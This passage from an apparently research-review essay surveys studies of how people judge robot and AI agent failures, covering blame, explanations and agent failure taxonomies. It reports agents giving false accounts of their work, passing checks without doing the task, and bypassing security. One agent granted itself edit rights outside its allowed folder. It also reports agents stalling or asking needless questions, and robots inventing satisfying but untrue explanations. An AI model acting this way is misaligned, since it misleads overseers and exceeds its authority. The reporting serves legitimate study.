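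Feeling threatened did not lead people to support restrictions either. Autonomy had no effect on support for banning advanced AI in any of the experiments. Sentience raised support in the second experiment, lowered it in the third and made no difference in the fourth.

Pauketat and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people who read that a robot was autonomous felt more threat to their safety and resources, and to human identity and uniqueness. They were also more likely to support a halt to robotics research. These feelings are closer to the harm concern because they include safety, but people can feel that robots threaten human uniqueness without fearing physical injury.

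### Who or what gets hurt

The kitchen robot could swing a full kettle into its owner, a dinner guest, a glass cabinet or its own control panel. People probably wouldn't regard these outcomes as equally bad, but there is surprisingly little evidence here of how they would rank them.

Morales, Carter and colleagues, in *Interaction Needs and Opportunities for Failing Robots*, describe earlier research in which Adubor and colleagues showed people staged videos of robots failing. People's judgements of how severe a failure was depended closely on the risk to humans and much less on the risk to the object or the task. This fits the role of dread in how people judge risk.

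Injury can rank below less serious failures when it is unlikely. In the dishwasher workshops, injury to the user had a lower risk score than washing the wrong thing or damaging property.

Morales and colleagues wanted to see how people behave after a robot has actually threatened them or damaged something. They invited 64 people to stand across a table from Baxter, a large red industrial robot, while it packed groceries. Baxter was safe to be near, but it was bigger than most of the participants and looked intimidating. It packed eight items correctly and failed with three:

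- **Risk to the person.** Baxter threw a foam potato over the participant's shoulder or waved a cereal box wildly near them.
- **Damage to property.** It crushed a bag of crisps or pushed the whole grocery bag onto the floor.
- **A harmless failure.** It tried to pick up a small cereal box and couldn't, which gave the participant a chance to help.

Half the participants had the chance to help before they saw the other failures, and 26 of the 32 (81.3 per cent) took it. The other half saw the threat and the damage first, and 19 of the 32 (59.4 per cent) helped. The difference only just reached statistical significance in a one-sided test for a decrease (p = 0.0497).

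Everyone in the second group had seen both a threat and some damage, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered or whether fear caused the decrease. Their chance to help also came at the end, with the eleventh item, when some may have been bored or tired. Only 17 of the 64 said that the robot's failures had discouraged them from helping, and 11 of those helped anyway. Three people mentioned wariness or safety, including one who was "ready to dodge any more projectiles".

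Fifty-three of the 64 participants did visibly move away from the threat. But stepping back from a flying potato could be a reflex, and people may not have believed they were in real danger. Thirty-one thought the failures were deliberate and another 16 weren't sure. Participants in a university experiment can reasonably assume that nobody will let a robot injure them.

The amount of property damage affected some ratings. People who saw the crushed crisps gave the robot 6.52 out of 10 for how far they could count on it to do its job, while those who saw the bag go on the floor gave it 5.31. The second group also rated their robot as less predictable. The larger property loss seems to have made people doubt the robot's ability, another example of harm and incompetence overlapping. Ratings did not differ between the two kinds of personal threat.

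People's fear of harm may also depend on whether they can reverse it. Morales and colleagues cite an experiment by Salem and colleagues in which a robot made mistakes and gave people odd instructions. People were more likely to follow the instructions when they could easily undo the damage. On that basis, a robot that tips clean washing onto the floor should worry its owner less than one that shrinks a wool jumper in a hot wash.

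There is less evidence on bystanders. The people who judged the streets in Seoul took the position of passers-by, but they did not compare themselves with the robot's owner. Morales and colleagues also mention a study by Rothenbücher and colleagues in which pedestrians met a car that appeared driverless because its driver was hidden in a costume. Some pedestrians showed clear signs of feeling at risk. Neither study shows whether people consider an injury to a bystander worse than the same injury to a user who chose to be there.

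People seem to worry about harm to the machine itself mainly for practical reasons. Participants in the soft-robot study feared that a rescue robot would break in rough conditions, presumably because it could then no longer rescue anyone. Some people may also care about the machine for its own sake. In the larger Corion experiments, describing AI as sentient increased agreement that robots and AIs deserve respect and that damaging them without their consent is wrong. These statements concern how people should treat machines, so the result doesn't show how bad people would think it if a robot damaged itself, for example by driving off a step.

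None of these studies compares all four victims. A fair test would keep the accident the same and change only who or what the kettle hits. The existing evidence reasonably supports ranking people above property, but the positions of the guest and the robot are guesses.

### Why blame is not expected harm

Another way to study harm is to ask whom people hold responsible after an accident. In *Hazardous machinery*, Dawtry and Callan (2023) ran three experiments to test whether people blame autonomous robots more than other machines.

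In the first two studies, with 145 and 143 participants, people read short accounts of accidents in places such as factories and hospitals. In one, a worker is repairing a conveyor belt when a metal rod goes through his shoulder. Some participants read that an "autonomous fabrication robot" was moving the rod, and others read that a "fabrication machine" was. The accounts were otherwise identical. Each person read eight accounts, four about robots and four about machines, and rated blame on a seven-point scale.

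People blamed robots more than machines, by 0.29 points in the first experiment and 0.35 in the second. They also thought the robots had more agency, meaning the ability to plan, choose and control their own behaviour. The more agency they saw in the robot or machine, the more they blamed it. They thought neither could feel anything, so a belief in the robot's feelings can't explain the extra blame. This resembles the Corion results, where autonomy affected perceived harm more consistently than sentience did.

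In the third experiment, 282 people read about a military robot that fired its gun during a raid, after which a civilian girl died. Half read that the robot had advanced sensors and needed little human oversight, and half read about a less sophisticated model. People blamed the advanced robot more, giving it an average blame score of 3.53, compared with 2.95 for the simpler one (d = 0.33).

Even 3.53 is below the middle of the scale, so on average people did not agree that the robot was to blame. They blamed the humans much more, rating the commanding officer about 5 and the robot's operator between 4.7 and 4.9. Neither rating changed significantly with the robot's sophistication. In the first experiment, people also blamed the safety manager about equally whether the accident involved a robot or a machine. People seem to add a little blame for the robot without blaming the humans any less.

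These findings are about blame for an injury that has already happened, so they can't show that people expect autonomous robots to cause more harm. Dawtry and Callan described the same accident to both groups and didn't ask how likely it was to happen again.

How much people fear a machine can differ from how much they blame it. A factory worker may be terrified of an old metal press that has crushed several hands, yet blame the manager who never repaired it. A robot with better sensors should be less likely to hit somebody by mistake, but people may blame it more when it does.

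## Why do unexplained actions count as a risk?

People object to unexplained actions partly because they suspect a hidden mistake and partly because they want a say in what the system does. Explanations tend to make people trust a system more, but the evidence that they help people notice its errors is much weaker.

### Four kinds of opacity

When the kitchen robot puts the heart tablets in a drawer, its owner may not know what it did, why it moved the tablets, what it will do next time, or how its software works, for example how it turns a camera image into a decision to pick something up. A video recording would show him what the robot did but not why, and he could learn to predict the robot quite well without understanding its software.

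Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025), in *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, asked 100 people what they would want to ask a household robot. Participants watched short videos of robots doing chores and read reports of a robot's day. They rated, from 1 to 5, how important it was that a robot could answer each of their questions. The researchers sorted the 1,893 questions into 12 categories. The table lists the six that seem closest to the four kinds of opacity.

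| What the person doesn't know | Category of question | Share of questions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the robot did | Details of the task | 21.4% | Whether it switched off the washing machine |
| What it will do | Potential problems | 6.1% | What happens if it drops some clothing |
| What it will do | Future actions | 4.3% | Whether it will dry the dishes next |
| Why it acted | Why-questions | 9.8% | Why it put the eggs in the fridge |
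| Why it acted | How it decided | 5.4% | How it chose what went in a lunchbox |
| How it works inside | Technical details | 2.7% | How it sees objects |

People asked what the robot had done more than twice as often as they asked why, and why-questions had the second-lowest average importance, at 3.58. People seldom asked how a robot would cope when something went wrong, but those questions had the highest average importance, at 4.01.

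These were questions, not complaints, and the robots in the videos mostly succeeded, so there was less to ask "why" about. Task details made up 36 per cent of questions about the written reports but only 16 per cent of questions about the videos, presumably because the videos already showed what happened. Someone who comes home after the robot has finished is in much the same position as the people who read the reports.

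In *REX*, Lee, Praveena and Mutlu (2024) described household robots to 162 people and got clearer complaints. Participants objected to vague explanations that didn't tell them why the robot had changed its plan. One person wanted reasons so they could trust the robot with future tasks, and expected to have to supervise it constantly without them. Reasons mattered to that person mainly because they helped predict what the robot would do.

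Lay people show little sign of worrying about a system's inner workings. Questions about technical details were the rarest category, and in the experiment by Hou and colleagues, reading that nobody understands how language models make decisions barely changed people's views. Specialists care more about how systems work. In *Ethical governance is essential to building trust in robotics and artificial intelligence*, Winfield and Jirotka (2018) ask how anyone could investigate the logic behind a disastrous decision. They describe a draft standard that sets separate levels of transparency for users, certification agencies and accident investigators.

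### When a robot changes the plan

Lee and colleagues studied what they call repair, in which a robot that can't carry out a request does something similar instead. They wrote six short stories in which a robot faces an unclear request, a clash with another person's instructions, a physical limit, or two of these at once. For five of the stories, the table shows the share of participants who thought the robot's alternative was inappropriate.

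| Request | Obstacle | What the robot did | Thought it inappropriate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bring a drink | The user didn't say which | Chose one from the user's habits and preferences | 18% |
| Put the groceries on the kitchen counter | Someone was painting the counter | Put them on the table | 11% |
| Walk the dogs | The robot wasn't physically able to | Opened the back door to let them out | 65% |
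| Clean the kitchen table | Someone was using the table | Cleaned the counter, as the user usually did before dinner | 37% |
| Fill the dining-room vase with garden flowers | The robot couldn't get outside | Took flowers from the living-room vase | 51.9% |

In the sixth story, a request clashed with both another person's instructions and the robot's physical limits, and 23.4 per cent thought the alternative was inappropriate.

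Each participant read one story in four versions, in random order. After each version, they rated their trust in the robot on 12 items and their satisfaction on seven. They also wrote about whether the action was appropriate and whether the explanation helped.

| Version | Action appropriate | Explanation helpful |
|---|---|---|
| The robot does nothing and explains nothing | 24.6% | 13.5% |
| It changes the plan and names the type of conflict | 47.5% | 58.0% |
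| It changes the plan and gives the reason for the conflict | 67.9% | 83.3% |
| It also explains why it chose this alternative | 76.5% | 93.2% |

The robot did the same thing in the last three versions, but many more people approved when it gave full reasons. Trust and satisfaction were also higher when it gave reasons than when it only named the type of conflict. Without reasons, the change of plan could look like a malfunction.

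The size of the effect is less certain. Everyone read all four versions, so they could easily see that the versions differed in their explanations. Some answers were also careless or hard to interpret, since 13.5 per cent called the explanation helpful when there was none. The robot never changed the plan silently, so the experiment can't show how people react to a change with no explanation at all.

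An explanation also can't make a bad plan safe. Participants worried that the dogs would get lost and that an open door would put the household at risk, and knowing why the robot had opened it removed neither danger.

The robot that cleaned the counter did no damage and had a sensible reason. It had learned that the user usually cleaned the counter before dinner. But this explanation revealed that the robot had been tracking the user's habits. One participant found this "creepy" and asked, "How did it even get to know my routine?" Without the explanation, a user might have been puzzled by the clean counter, but wouldn't have known about the tracking, which was more worrying.

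It is hard to say how much of the disapproval came from the explanation, because the 37 per cent figure combines all three versions in which the robot changed the plan, and some people may just have wanted a clean table. Explanations don't always have this effect. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) cites work on voice assistants in which explanations about privacy seemed to reduce people's concerns. Perhaps people feel reassured when they hear how a device protects data they know it has, but uneasy when they learn it was collecting data they didn't know about.

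### What people wanted instead

In a second study, 24 people talked to a physical robot called Temi about similar stories. The robot gave prepared answers when they asked what it had done and why. Eight people considered safety risks, eight privacy risks and eight complexity, meaning extra work or expense for the user. Each person saw the robot do nothing, change the plan without explanation, and change it with a full explanation. The researchers then interviewed them.

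Only four of the eight people in the privacy group thought the risks were severe, even though the stories involved a robot that read text messages and eavesdropped on conversations. Several were willing to let the robot act alone within limits they had set, such as which information it could use and which rooms it could enter. They wanted detailed explanations, including where the robot got its information. They could not have learned from a general summary whether it had stayed within those limits.

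In the complexity group, five of the eight people thought the risks were severe, and what people wanted depended on how serious the mistake was. If the robot put some toys in the wrong place, a short explanation was enough, because the room was still mostly tidy. People did mind when it spilled the groceries while trying to open a door, because someone had to clean them up and replace them. In such cases they wanted the robot to stop at the door, explain the problem in detail and suggest alternatives.

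Seven of the eight people in the safety group called the risks severe. Participants generally wanted the robot to stop and consult them before doing anything else. If the robot explains an action beforehand, the user can prevent it rather than only hear it justified afterwards. The study had eight people in each group, all recruited through university mailing lists, so it is better evidence of what people might want than of how many want it.

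### A warning sign or a loss of control?

There are two plausible accounts of why unexplained actions worry people. On the warning-sign account, they matter only because they may be signs of incompetence or harm. The owner dislikes finding his tablets in the drawer because the robot may have mistaken them for sweets, or may hide something more important next time. If he knew the robot was reliable and the drawer was a good place for them, he would stop worrying.

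On the control account, he would object even if the outcome were good, because they are his tablets, nobody asked him, and he can't argue with a decision if he doesn't know the reason for it.

An experiment could separate the warning-sign account from the control account. Researchers would tell participants that the robot had moved 10,000 objects without a mistake, and describe a case in which the owner agreed that the new place was better. Some participants would read that the robot had explained itself, and others that it hadn't. If the objections to the unexplained move disappeared, the warning-sign account would be enough. If they remained, the researchers could let some participants veto or undo the robot's actions, still without giving them an explanation. The control account predicts that this would reduce objections even to a robot that never makes mistakes.

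The closest evidence comes from *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022), which reports seven studies with 2,475 people. Participants rated how important it was that people could understand or explain an AI system's decisions "even if it performs accurately", and the average was 3.70 out of 5 in a representative American sample and 3.68 in a British one. In a further study, people valued explanations largely independently of how accurate the system was, which suggests that they don't want explanations only as a check on accuracy.

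People also cared more about explanations when a system handed out something scarce, such as vaccines or seats for standby passengers. In an experiment with 84 people, scarcity and high stakes independently raised the importance people placed on an explanation. Nussberger and colleagues connect the scarcity effect to fairness. Someone who doesn't get the last seat may want to check that the procedure was fair, even if the system makes few errors.

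But a system that is accurate in general can still be wrong in a particular case. A patient who knows that a system is right 95 per cent of the time still can't tell whether it is wrong about her, and an explanation might help her find out. The warning-sign account can therefore partly explain why people want explanations even from accurate systems.

People did not rate explanations as significantly more important when an AI made the decision than when it only advised a human. This also seems to count against the control account, since one might expect a difference if people were worried about losing control. However, the human was usually someone else, such as a doctor, so participants may have felt they had little control either way.

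When people had to choose between accuracy and explanations, they chose accuracy, especially when the stakes were high or the resource was scarce. This suggests that few people would accept many more wrong diagnoses in exchange for better explanations. They may still have wanted explanations for reasons other than checking accuracy, even though they valued accuracy more.

Whether people prefer accuracy or explanations also depends on the setting. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* describes two citizens' juries in the UK, each with 18 members who deliberated for five days. The jurors preferred accuracy in healthcare, but valued explanations at least as much as accuracy in other settings. One reason was that explanations help people learn and improve their prospects. For example, a job applicant who knows why a system rejected her can prepare better for her next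 application, even if the rejection was correct.

The evidence suggests that the warning-sign account is incomplete, but it doesn't show how much of people's concern is about control. The counter-cleaning robot seems to support the control account, because people were uneasy about a harmless action with a clear reason. But being watched at home may itself feel like a harm, and the user hadn't got the clean table they asked for. None of these studies varies whether people can contest an outcome they have been told is good.

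### Do explanations help people find errors?

An explanation can help people detect errors only if it affects their reactions to right and wrong answers differently. If it makes people accept both more often, it has only raised their trust.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested this with hard science and mathematics problems. They recruited people who had finished high school and so could follow an explanation but probably couldn't solve the problems. Each person judged eight AI answers, four of them wrong, and earned $0.25 for each correct judgement. One of the five groups of 25 people saw only the answers. Each of the other groups also saw either the model's reasoning trace (the text it generates before its answer), a summary of the trace, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it.

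| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Found the explanation helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | – |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 56.5% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 64.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 72.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only two-sided arguments improve people's judgement. Their figures only partly support this. Seeing the trace led people to accept more right answers but not more wrong ones. People who saw it judged 60.4 per cent of answers correctly, the same as those who saw arguments on both sides.

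People accepted wrong answers more often only with the one-sided argument, by about four percentage points. Each figure for wrong answers comes from about 100 judgements, so a gap of four or even seven points could easily be chance. Two-sided arguments look promising because they moved both figures in the right direction, but they need a larger test.

Experience with AI may also matter. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants without AI experience accepted wrong suggestions 73.3 per cent of the time and right ones 76.7 per cent of the time when these came with a written explanation. For participants with AI experience, the figures were 36.9 and 51.1 per cent, so they were much harder to persuade and somewhat better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones.

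AI agents are harder to check because a single task can involve dozens of steps. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of a web-browsing agent, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In one task, the agent compared the cost of annual passes and daily tickets for an aquarium, and ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of the users in those six attempts noticed, although the agent's list of steps was on the screen. Participants found such lists long and repetitive.

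The researchers then tried shorter summaries. People caught 39 per cent of wrong results with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65 per cent with a checklist of requirements the result had to meet. The tasks differed between the summaries, so the comparison is rough. People who missed errors often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. But an agent can visit sensible websites in a sensible order and still copy down the wrong price.

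In the last study, participants used both an ordinary list of steps and a new display that included the checklist and the agent's assumptions. They judged 35 of 48 results correctly with the ordinary list and 37 of 48 with the new display. The new display cut the average time to catch an error from 271 to 230 seconds. But when participants missed an error, their average confidence was higher with the new display (4.82 out of 7) than with the ordinary list (3.64). With so few people, the true increase could be very small or very large.

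Omissions may be especially hard to spot. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) reports that people were worst at detecting flaws in an AI's reasoning when the flaw was a missing step. Those who missed a flaw trusted the output about as much as people who had seen sound reasoning. People may also check less carefully in everyday life than in an experiment. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews in which 17 developers described overseeing agents mainly through spot checks and rules of thumb.

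These experiments tested AI answers and agents, not physical robots. Lee and colleagues measured trust in robots and satisfaction with them, but not whether explanations helped people notice a robot's mistakes.

### Satisfying explanations and true ones

An explanation can make users feel that they understand what happened without describing what actually led to the action. Someone who can't see inside the system may have no way to tell whether a satisfying explanation is also true.

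Palod and colleagues asked people whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. The one-sided argument scored highest, at 83 per cent, although a different model had written it after the answer was produced, so it could not have been a record of how the first model reached that answer. The reasoning trace scored lowest, and even a trace may not accurately describe the model's internal computations.

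The same problem can affect robots that talk. Wachowiak and colleagues warn that if a robot doesn't record why it acted, the language model that answers questions for it may invent a reason. Suppose the kitchen robot really did mistake the tablets for sweets. When the owner asks about them, the robot replies that it put them out of reach of visiting children. Pleased with its foresight, he asks nothing more. The robot still can't tell tablets from sweets, and next time it may serve the tablets to guests.

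In this way, a satisfying explanation can make a system less safe even if the system makes no more errors than before. Suppose the robot does 20 strange things in a month, and ten of them are mistakes. Without explanations, the owner checks all 20 and finds all ten mistakes. When the robot gives a plausible reason for each, he checks only four. If the reasons sound equally good whether or not the robot was right, he will find two mistakes on average and miss eight. But a true explanation, such as "I thought they were sweets", would show him the mistake.

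Similarly, in the experiment with reasoning traces, people accepted 86.7 per cent of the answers when they found the trace helpful and 35.6 per cent when they found it unhelpful. But they judged a larger share of answers correctly when they found the trace unhelpful (66.7 per cent, compared with 55.8 per cent). Unconvincing traces may have improved their judgement by making them suspicious.

The agent checklist had the same weakness. It showed a green tick beside each requirement that was met according to the agent's own account, even when that account was wrong. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the ticks contributed to people's misplaced confidence.

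A true explanation isn't always useful, since a complete record of an agent's steps can be too long for anyone to read. An explanation can also help people find errors without describing the system's process. For example, arguments for and against an answer can give people a reason to doubt it.

A developer who chooses explanations by how much users like them could therefore make a poor choice. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, people found the one-sided argument most helpful, but they also accepted wrong answers most often when they saw it. In the kitchen counter case, the true explanation made people uneasy. Saying only that the counter looked dirty would probably have caused less unease, but the user wouldn't have known that the robot was recording their routine and couldn't have asked it to stop.

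## How do priorities change once people have used agents?

People who use AI agents complain most often about agents that waste time or ignore instructions, but they consider it far more serious when an agent bypasses security controls or leaks information. They also take a failure less seriously if it has happened to them. They may have learned to cope with it, or people whose agents did real damage may have stopped using them.

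### What users complain about

Mittal and colleagues searched Reddit for cases in which an agent carried out a task in a way its user did not expect or want. An agent can finish the job and still fail in this sense, for example by rewriting ten files when the user asked it to change one. The researchers grouped their 23 categories of failure into seven groups and named the scheme MANDATE, an acronym of the group names. The table shows each group's share of the 6,623 failures they found in posts from January 2025 to June 2026. The last column is an interpretation.

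| Group | Share of failures | What the agent does | Nearest concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Termination and resources | 29.0% | Runs on without progress, wastes time or money, or stops too early | Unhelpfulness |
| Adherence | 26.8% | Ignores an instruction or departs from the expected plan | Incompetence or opacity |
| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | Gives a false account of its actions, tools, surroundings or sources | Opacity |
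| Autonomy boundaries | 15.7% | Oversteps its authority, or asks when it has no need to | Opacity, harm or unhelpfulness |
| Social norms | 6.8% | Flatters the user or sounds too sure of itself | None |
| Exposure of information | 2.5% | Reveals private data | None |
| Deceptive optimisation | 1.9% | Passes a check without doing the real task | Opacity |

Unhelpfulness ranks first here, which it did not do on its own in any of the chatbot or robot surveys. But the researchers had excluded pure capability failures, so incompetence was unlikely to rank first, and some of the stalling may be due to inability.

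The largest category of complaint, at 15.4 per cent, is agents that keep running without making progress. One user described an agent that apologised 64 times and tried 294 times to stop itself. Ignored instructions (13.0 per cent), departures from the plan (11.5 per cent) and false reports of what the agent had done (10.3 per cent) follow. Users complained more than three times as often about agents that took consequential steps without asking (4.2 per cent) as about agents that asked needlessly (1.2 per cent).

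Over the 18 months, the share of complaints about ignored instructions and plans fell from 31.43 to 20.65 per cent, while the share about stalling, waste and stopping early rose by an average of 0.60 percentage points a month. Mittal and colleagues suggest that agents got better at following instructions, so people gave them bigger tasks, on which an agent can waste more time and money.

These are shares, so when one group falls, the others rise even if nobody complains about them more often. A change in who was posting could also have affected the trend. Idle agents were most prominent in the communities for people who run models on their own computers, while posts in the largest community for users of Anthropic's Claude were the most likely to describe misrepresentation and flattery.

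### Incompetence in browsing agents

Some agents operate a graphical user interface (GUI), the windows and buttons on a screen, by clicking and typing as a person would. In *Characterizing Unintended Consequences in Human-GUI Agent Collaboration for Web Browsing*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) analysed 221 Reddit posts about such agents and interviewed 14 users. They included capability failures in the study and found many, at every stage from understanding the request to recovering from errors.

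One agent took "spreadsheet" to mean "questionnaire" and produced a survey. Another selected flights for the 18th and 27th instead of the 19th and 26th. A third accidentally stopped a long screen recording and lost all the footage, which was both incompetent and damaging to the user's property.

Users also found the agents unhelpful. One said an agent spent more than two hours on a task that would have taken three minutes by hand. Another paid almost $3 for a simple picture of a cat. Some agents asked for confirmation so often that people felt they might as well do the work themselves.

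Most of these complaints describe things that had happened, while many of the security and privacy worries were about things that might. This resembles the case of the dropped plate and the scald, where people have experienced the first and fear the second. People feared that an agent would stay logged in to their accounts, that someone would sell the data in the screenshots it took after every click, or that hidden instructions on a web page would make it act on a criminal's behalf. The division isn't complete, since users also reported agents that tried to install software without permission and one that ordered two items without telling its owner.

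Zhang and colleagues don't report how many people mentioned each problem, so their study doesn't show how incompetence ranks against the other concerns. Twelve of the 14 interviewees were men, and most worked or studied in fields where people pick up new technology early. Newer agents may click more accurately than the ones these people used, though that wouldn't by itself make them safer with passwords.

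The users had found ways to protect themselves. Some ran agents inside an isolated virtual computer or restricted them to a single folder. One sent blank data in place of personal details. Others wrote very detailed instructions, which improved the results but used up some of the time the agent was supposed to save.

### The most serious failures are hard to notice

Mittal and colleagues had 73 people rate scenarios. These people used agents heavily, averaging 4.73 on a five-point scale where 5 meant many times a day. They scored severity from 1 ("not at all serious") to 5 ("extremely serious"). The table lists the five failures whose ratings were reliably different from the rest.

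| Failure | Mean severity |
|---|---|
| Bypasses a security control | 4.24 |
| Exposes private information | 4.14 |
| Stops before the task is finished | 2.35 |
| Asks for permission needlessly | 1.93 |
| Gives a false account of its own tools | 1.83 |

Each failure had so few raters that the order of the other 18 is uncertain. In addition, 45 per cent of participants were software engineers, who know what can happen when a program switches off a safeguard. People who use agents to book holidays might rank a wrong booking first if it were on the list.

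The low score for needless questions covers a single kind of incident, and the annoyance may add up. If an agent asks 60 questions a day and each takes 20 seconds to answer, the user loses 20 minutes. One Reddit user complained of having to "babysit" an agent so closely that the task took several times longer than doing it alone.

Participants also rated how easy each failure was to notice. Across the 23 categories, failures rated as more severe tended to be rated as harder to notice (rank correlation −0.61, where −1 would mean the two orders were exact opposites). The failures that people considered serious but hard to notice included bypassing security, taking consequential steps without asking, handing work to other agents without permission, and falsely reporting that a job was done.

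In one scenario, a company lets an agent change files only in a test folder. Without telling anyone, the agent gives itself permission to edit a settings file elsewhere and overwrites it. The finished work could still look normal.

Mittal and colleagues interpret the correlation as a sign that failures seem worse when people can't see them. That is plausible, because a user can stop a visible failure before it does much damage. But the correlation doesn't show that hiding a failure makes people rate it as more serious, because agents may have more opportunities to do serious damage in places where users rarely look, such as system settings.

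People are also more likely to report a failure if it is easy to notice. Fifteen of 17 raters had encountered an agent that gave in to them against the evidence, which is easy to see in a chat. Five of 17 had encountered one that bypassed security, and one of 14 had encountered one that exposed private information. Agents may have exposed some of the other 13 raters' information without their knowing.

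Asking people to recall failures doesn't make up for this. At the start of the study, the researchers asked participants to describe a time when an agent had let them down. Only 36 described a specific failure of the relevant kind, and their accounts covered 14 of the 23 categories. How often people recalled a failure unaided was almost uncorrelated with how many had experienced it (−0.060). Nobody mentioned excessive flattery, though 13 of the 16 people who rated it had experienced it. The correlation for the Reddit ranking was also close to zero (0.031).

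These two figures are weaker evidence than they look. The 36 accounts average fewer than two per category, so the recall ranking would be unreliable even if everyone had a perfect memory. With only 23 categories, a moderate correlation could also go undetected. Participants also had to think of something that went wrong, which may not bring flattery to mind. Still, there is little reason to treat either the stories people tell or the complaints they post as a guide to what most users experience.

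Research doesn't concentrate on the failures users encounter most, either. Mittal and colleagues scored how well developed the research on each failure was, based on evidence such as benchmarks, literature surveys and dedicated workshops. Failures that more people had experienced tended to have less developed research (a correlation of −0.46). Eleven of 17 raters had seen an agent keep running without making progress, yet the search found only three papers proposing remedies, none of which had been tested on agents working for a user. Information leaks, by contrast, have an established field of research, which may be sensible given how serious they can be.

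### Regret when nothing went wrong

People can object to an agent's action even when it did the job well. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, call this delegation regret. The user regrets that the agent acted without authorisation, not that it made a mistake. Because the user understands what happened, the researchers distinguish delegation regret from automation surprise, an older term for the confusion pilots feel when a cockpit system does something correct but unexpected.

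In one study, 20 computer science students used OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own computer, for five tasks. The students knew chatbots well but had little experience with agents. After each task, they rated the result, their trust in the agent and how much they wanted it to ask before acting, all from 1 to 5.

| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted it to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
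| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which file to submit for an assignment | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The agent sent the email without showing it to the student first. All 20 students mentioned this when describing the most confusing or risky part of the task, and 18 wanted a preview. The assignment task was meant to have the highest stakes, but students didn't react to it this way, presumably because the agent only recommended a file and they could check it.

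Pochampally and colleagues conclude that people withdraw trust when an action is irreversible and other people can see it, and that high stakes alone are not enough. They acknowledge that the email task also differed in other ways. The email had the lowest success rating of the five results, so people may have lost some trust because they were disappointed with the writing. Disappointment is a poorer explanation for the demand to be asked first, which was much stronger for the email than for anything else.

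It is also debatable whether the agent exceeded its authority. The task was to draft and send an email, and one student admitted telling the agent to send it but still thought a person should review it first. An agent that does exactly what it was told has arguably stayed within its authority. The students seem to have wanted a chance to cancel the email before it went out, even after telling the agent to send it.

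The schedule is a clearer case of an unexplained action. The agent saved a file nobody had asked for, and eight of the 20 students were surprised to find it. One complained that the agent hadn't mentioned it. The file did no harm, but the students learned that the agent could change things on the computer without telling them.

This study also gives some evidence of how concerns change with use. Beforehand, 15 students were worried about security and unintended actions, 14 about privacy and 13 about accuracy. After an hour or less with the agent, they had a much more specific complaint about one missing step. At the end, 18 thought OpenClaw was riskier than an ordinary chatbot, but 14 thought it was more capable, and none refused to use it again. The evidence for a change is only suggestive because the students answered different questions before and after. They also all did the tasks in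 the same order, with invented documents and a test email account.

The students' wish to approve an agent's actions is compatible with the heavy users' complaints about pointless questions. A needless question takes a few seconds to answer, whereas an unwanted email to a professor can't be taken back. Both groups could reasonably want an agent that asks before sending an email but not before searching a folder.

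### Do people mind a failure less once they have had it?

Mittal and colleagues collected 365 ratings. In 187 of them, the participant had experienced the failure. In 114, the participant hadn't but thought it plausible, and in the rest the participant thought it implausible. The table shows the difference, in points on a five-point scale, between the average ratings of people who hadn't experienced a failure and those of people who had.

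| People without experience | Severity | Ease of noticing | Willingness to delegate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thought it plausible | +0.60 | −0.48 | −0.87 |
| Thought it implausible | +0.84 | −0.34 (not significant) | −0.98 |

People who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious and easier to notice than the others did, and were more willing to delegate again. But they were rating the most recent time it had happened to them, while the others had just read a scenario about the failure and rated how serious it would be if it ever happened.

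Some of the scenarios were alarming. In one, an agent departs from its plan and wipes all of an app's live data. When rating departures from a plan, a participant whose own agent had once skipped a routine test would think of that test. Someone without such a memory would probably think of the lost data and so give a higher score.

Almost everyone who rated exposed information had to imagine it, which may have raised its severity score relative to other failures. But this can't explain the whole difference, because exposed information scored 2.2 points higher than needless questions, and experience changed scores by less than one point. Lack of experience could also explain part of the link between severity and poor noticeability, since failures that few people have experienced will tend to score higher on severity and lower on noticeability.

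Participants who had experienced a failure also described different remedies from those who had only imagined one. Among those with experience, the most common long-term remedy was changing the agent's instructions (36 per cent of the remedies they described). They tended to restrict permissions after an agent overstepped its authority, and to check the work themselves after it misreported something. Those who had only imagined a failure were more likely to suggest restricting permissions.

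New instructions are a little odd as a popular choice, because ignored instructions are one of the most common complaints on Reddit. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to fix two errors and change nothing else, and has it repeat the rules back, but the agent then rewrites much of the project. A stricter instruction may not help much with an agent like that, but restricting which files it can open would.

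People may also give a low severity rating to a failure that caused them a lot of work. One participant inspected everything the agent had changed, threw it all away and redid the job by hand, then rated the failure "slightly serious" and said they were somewhat likely to delegate again.

### The description–experience gap

Mittal and colleagues compare their result to the description–experience gap, a well-studied pattern in how people take risks. People tend to act as if a rare bad outcome were more likely than it is when they have read about it, and less likely than it is when they have learned about the risk by trying it.

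Hertwig and Wulff (2021), in *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk*, illustrate this with a choice between two options:

- **Option A:** a 10 per cent chance of losing 32 and a 90 per cent chance of losing nothing
- **Option B:** a certain loss of 3

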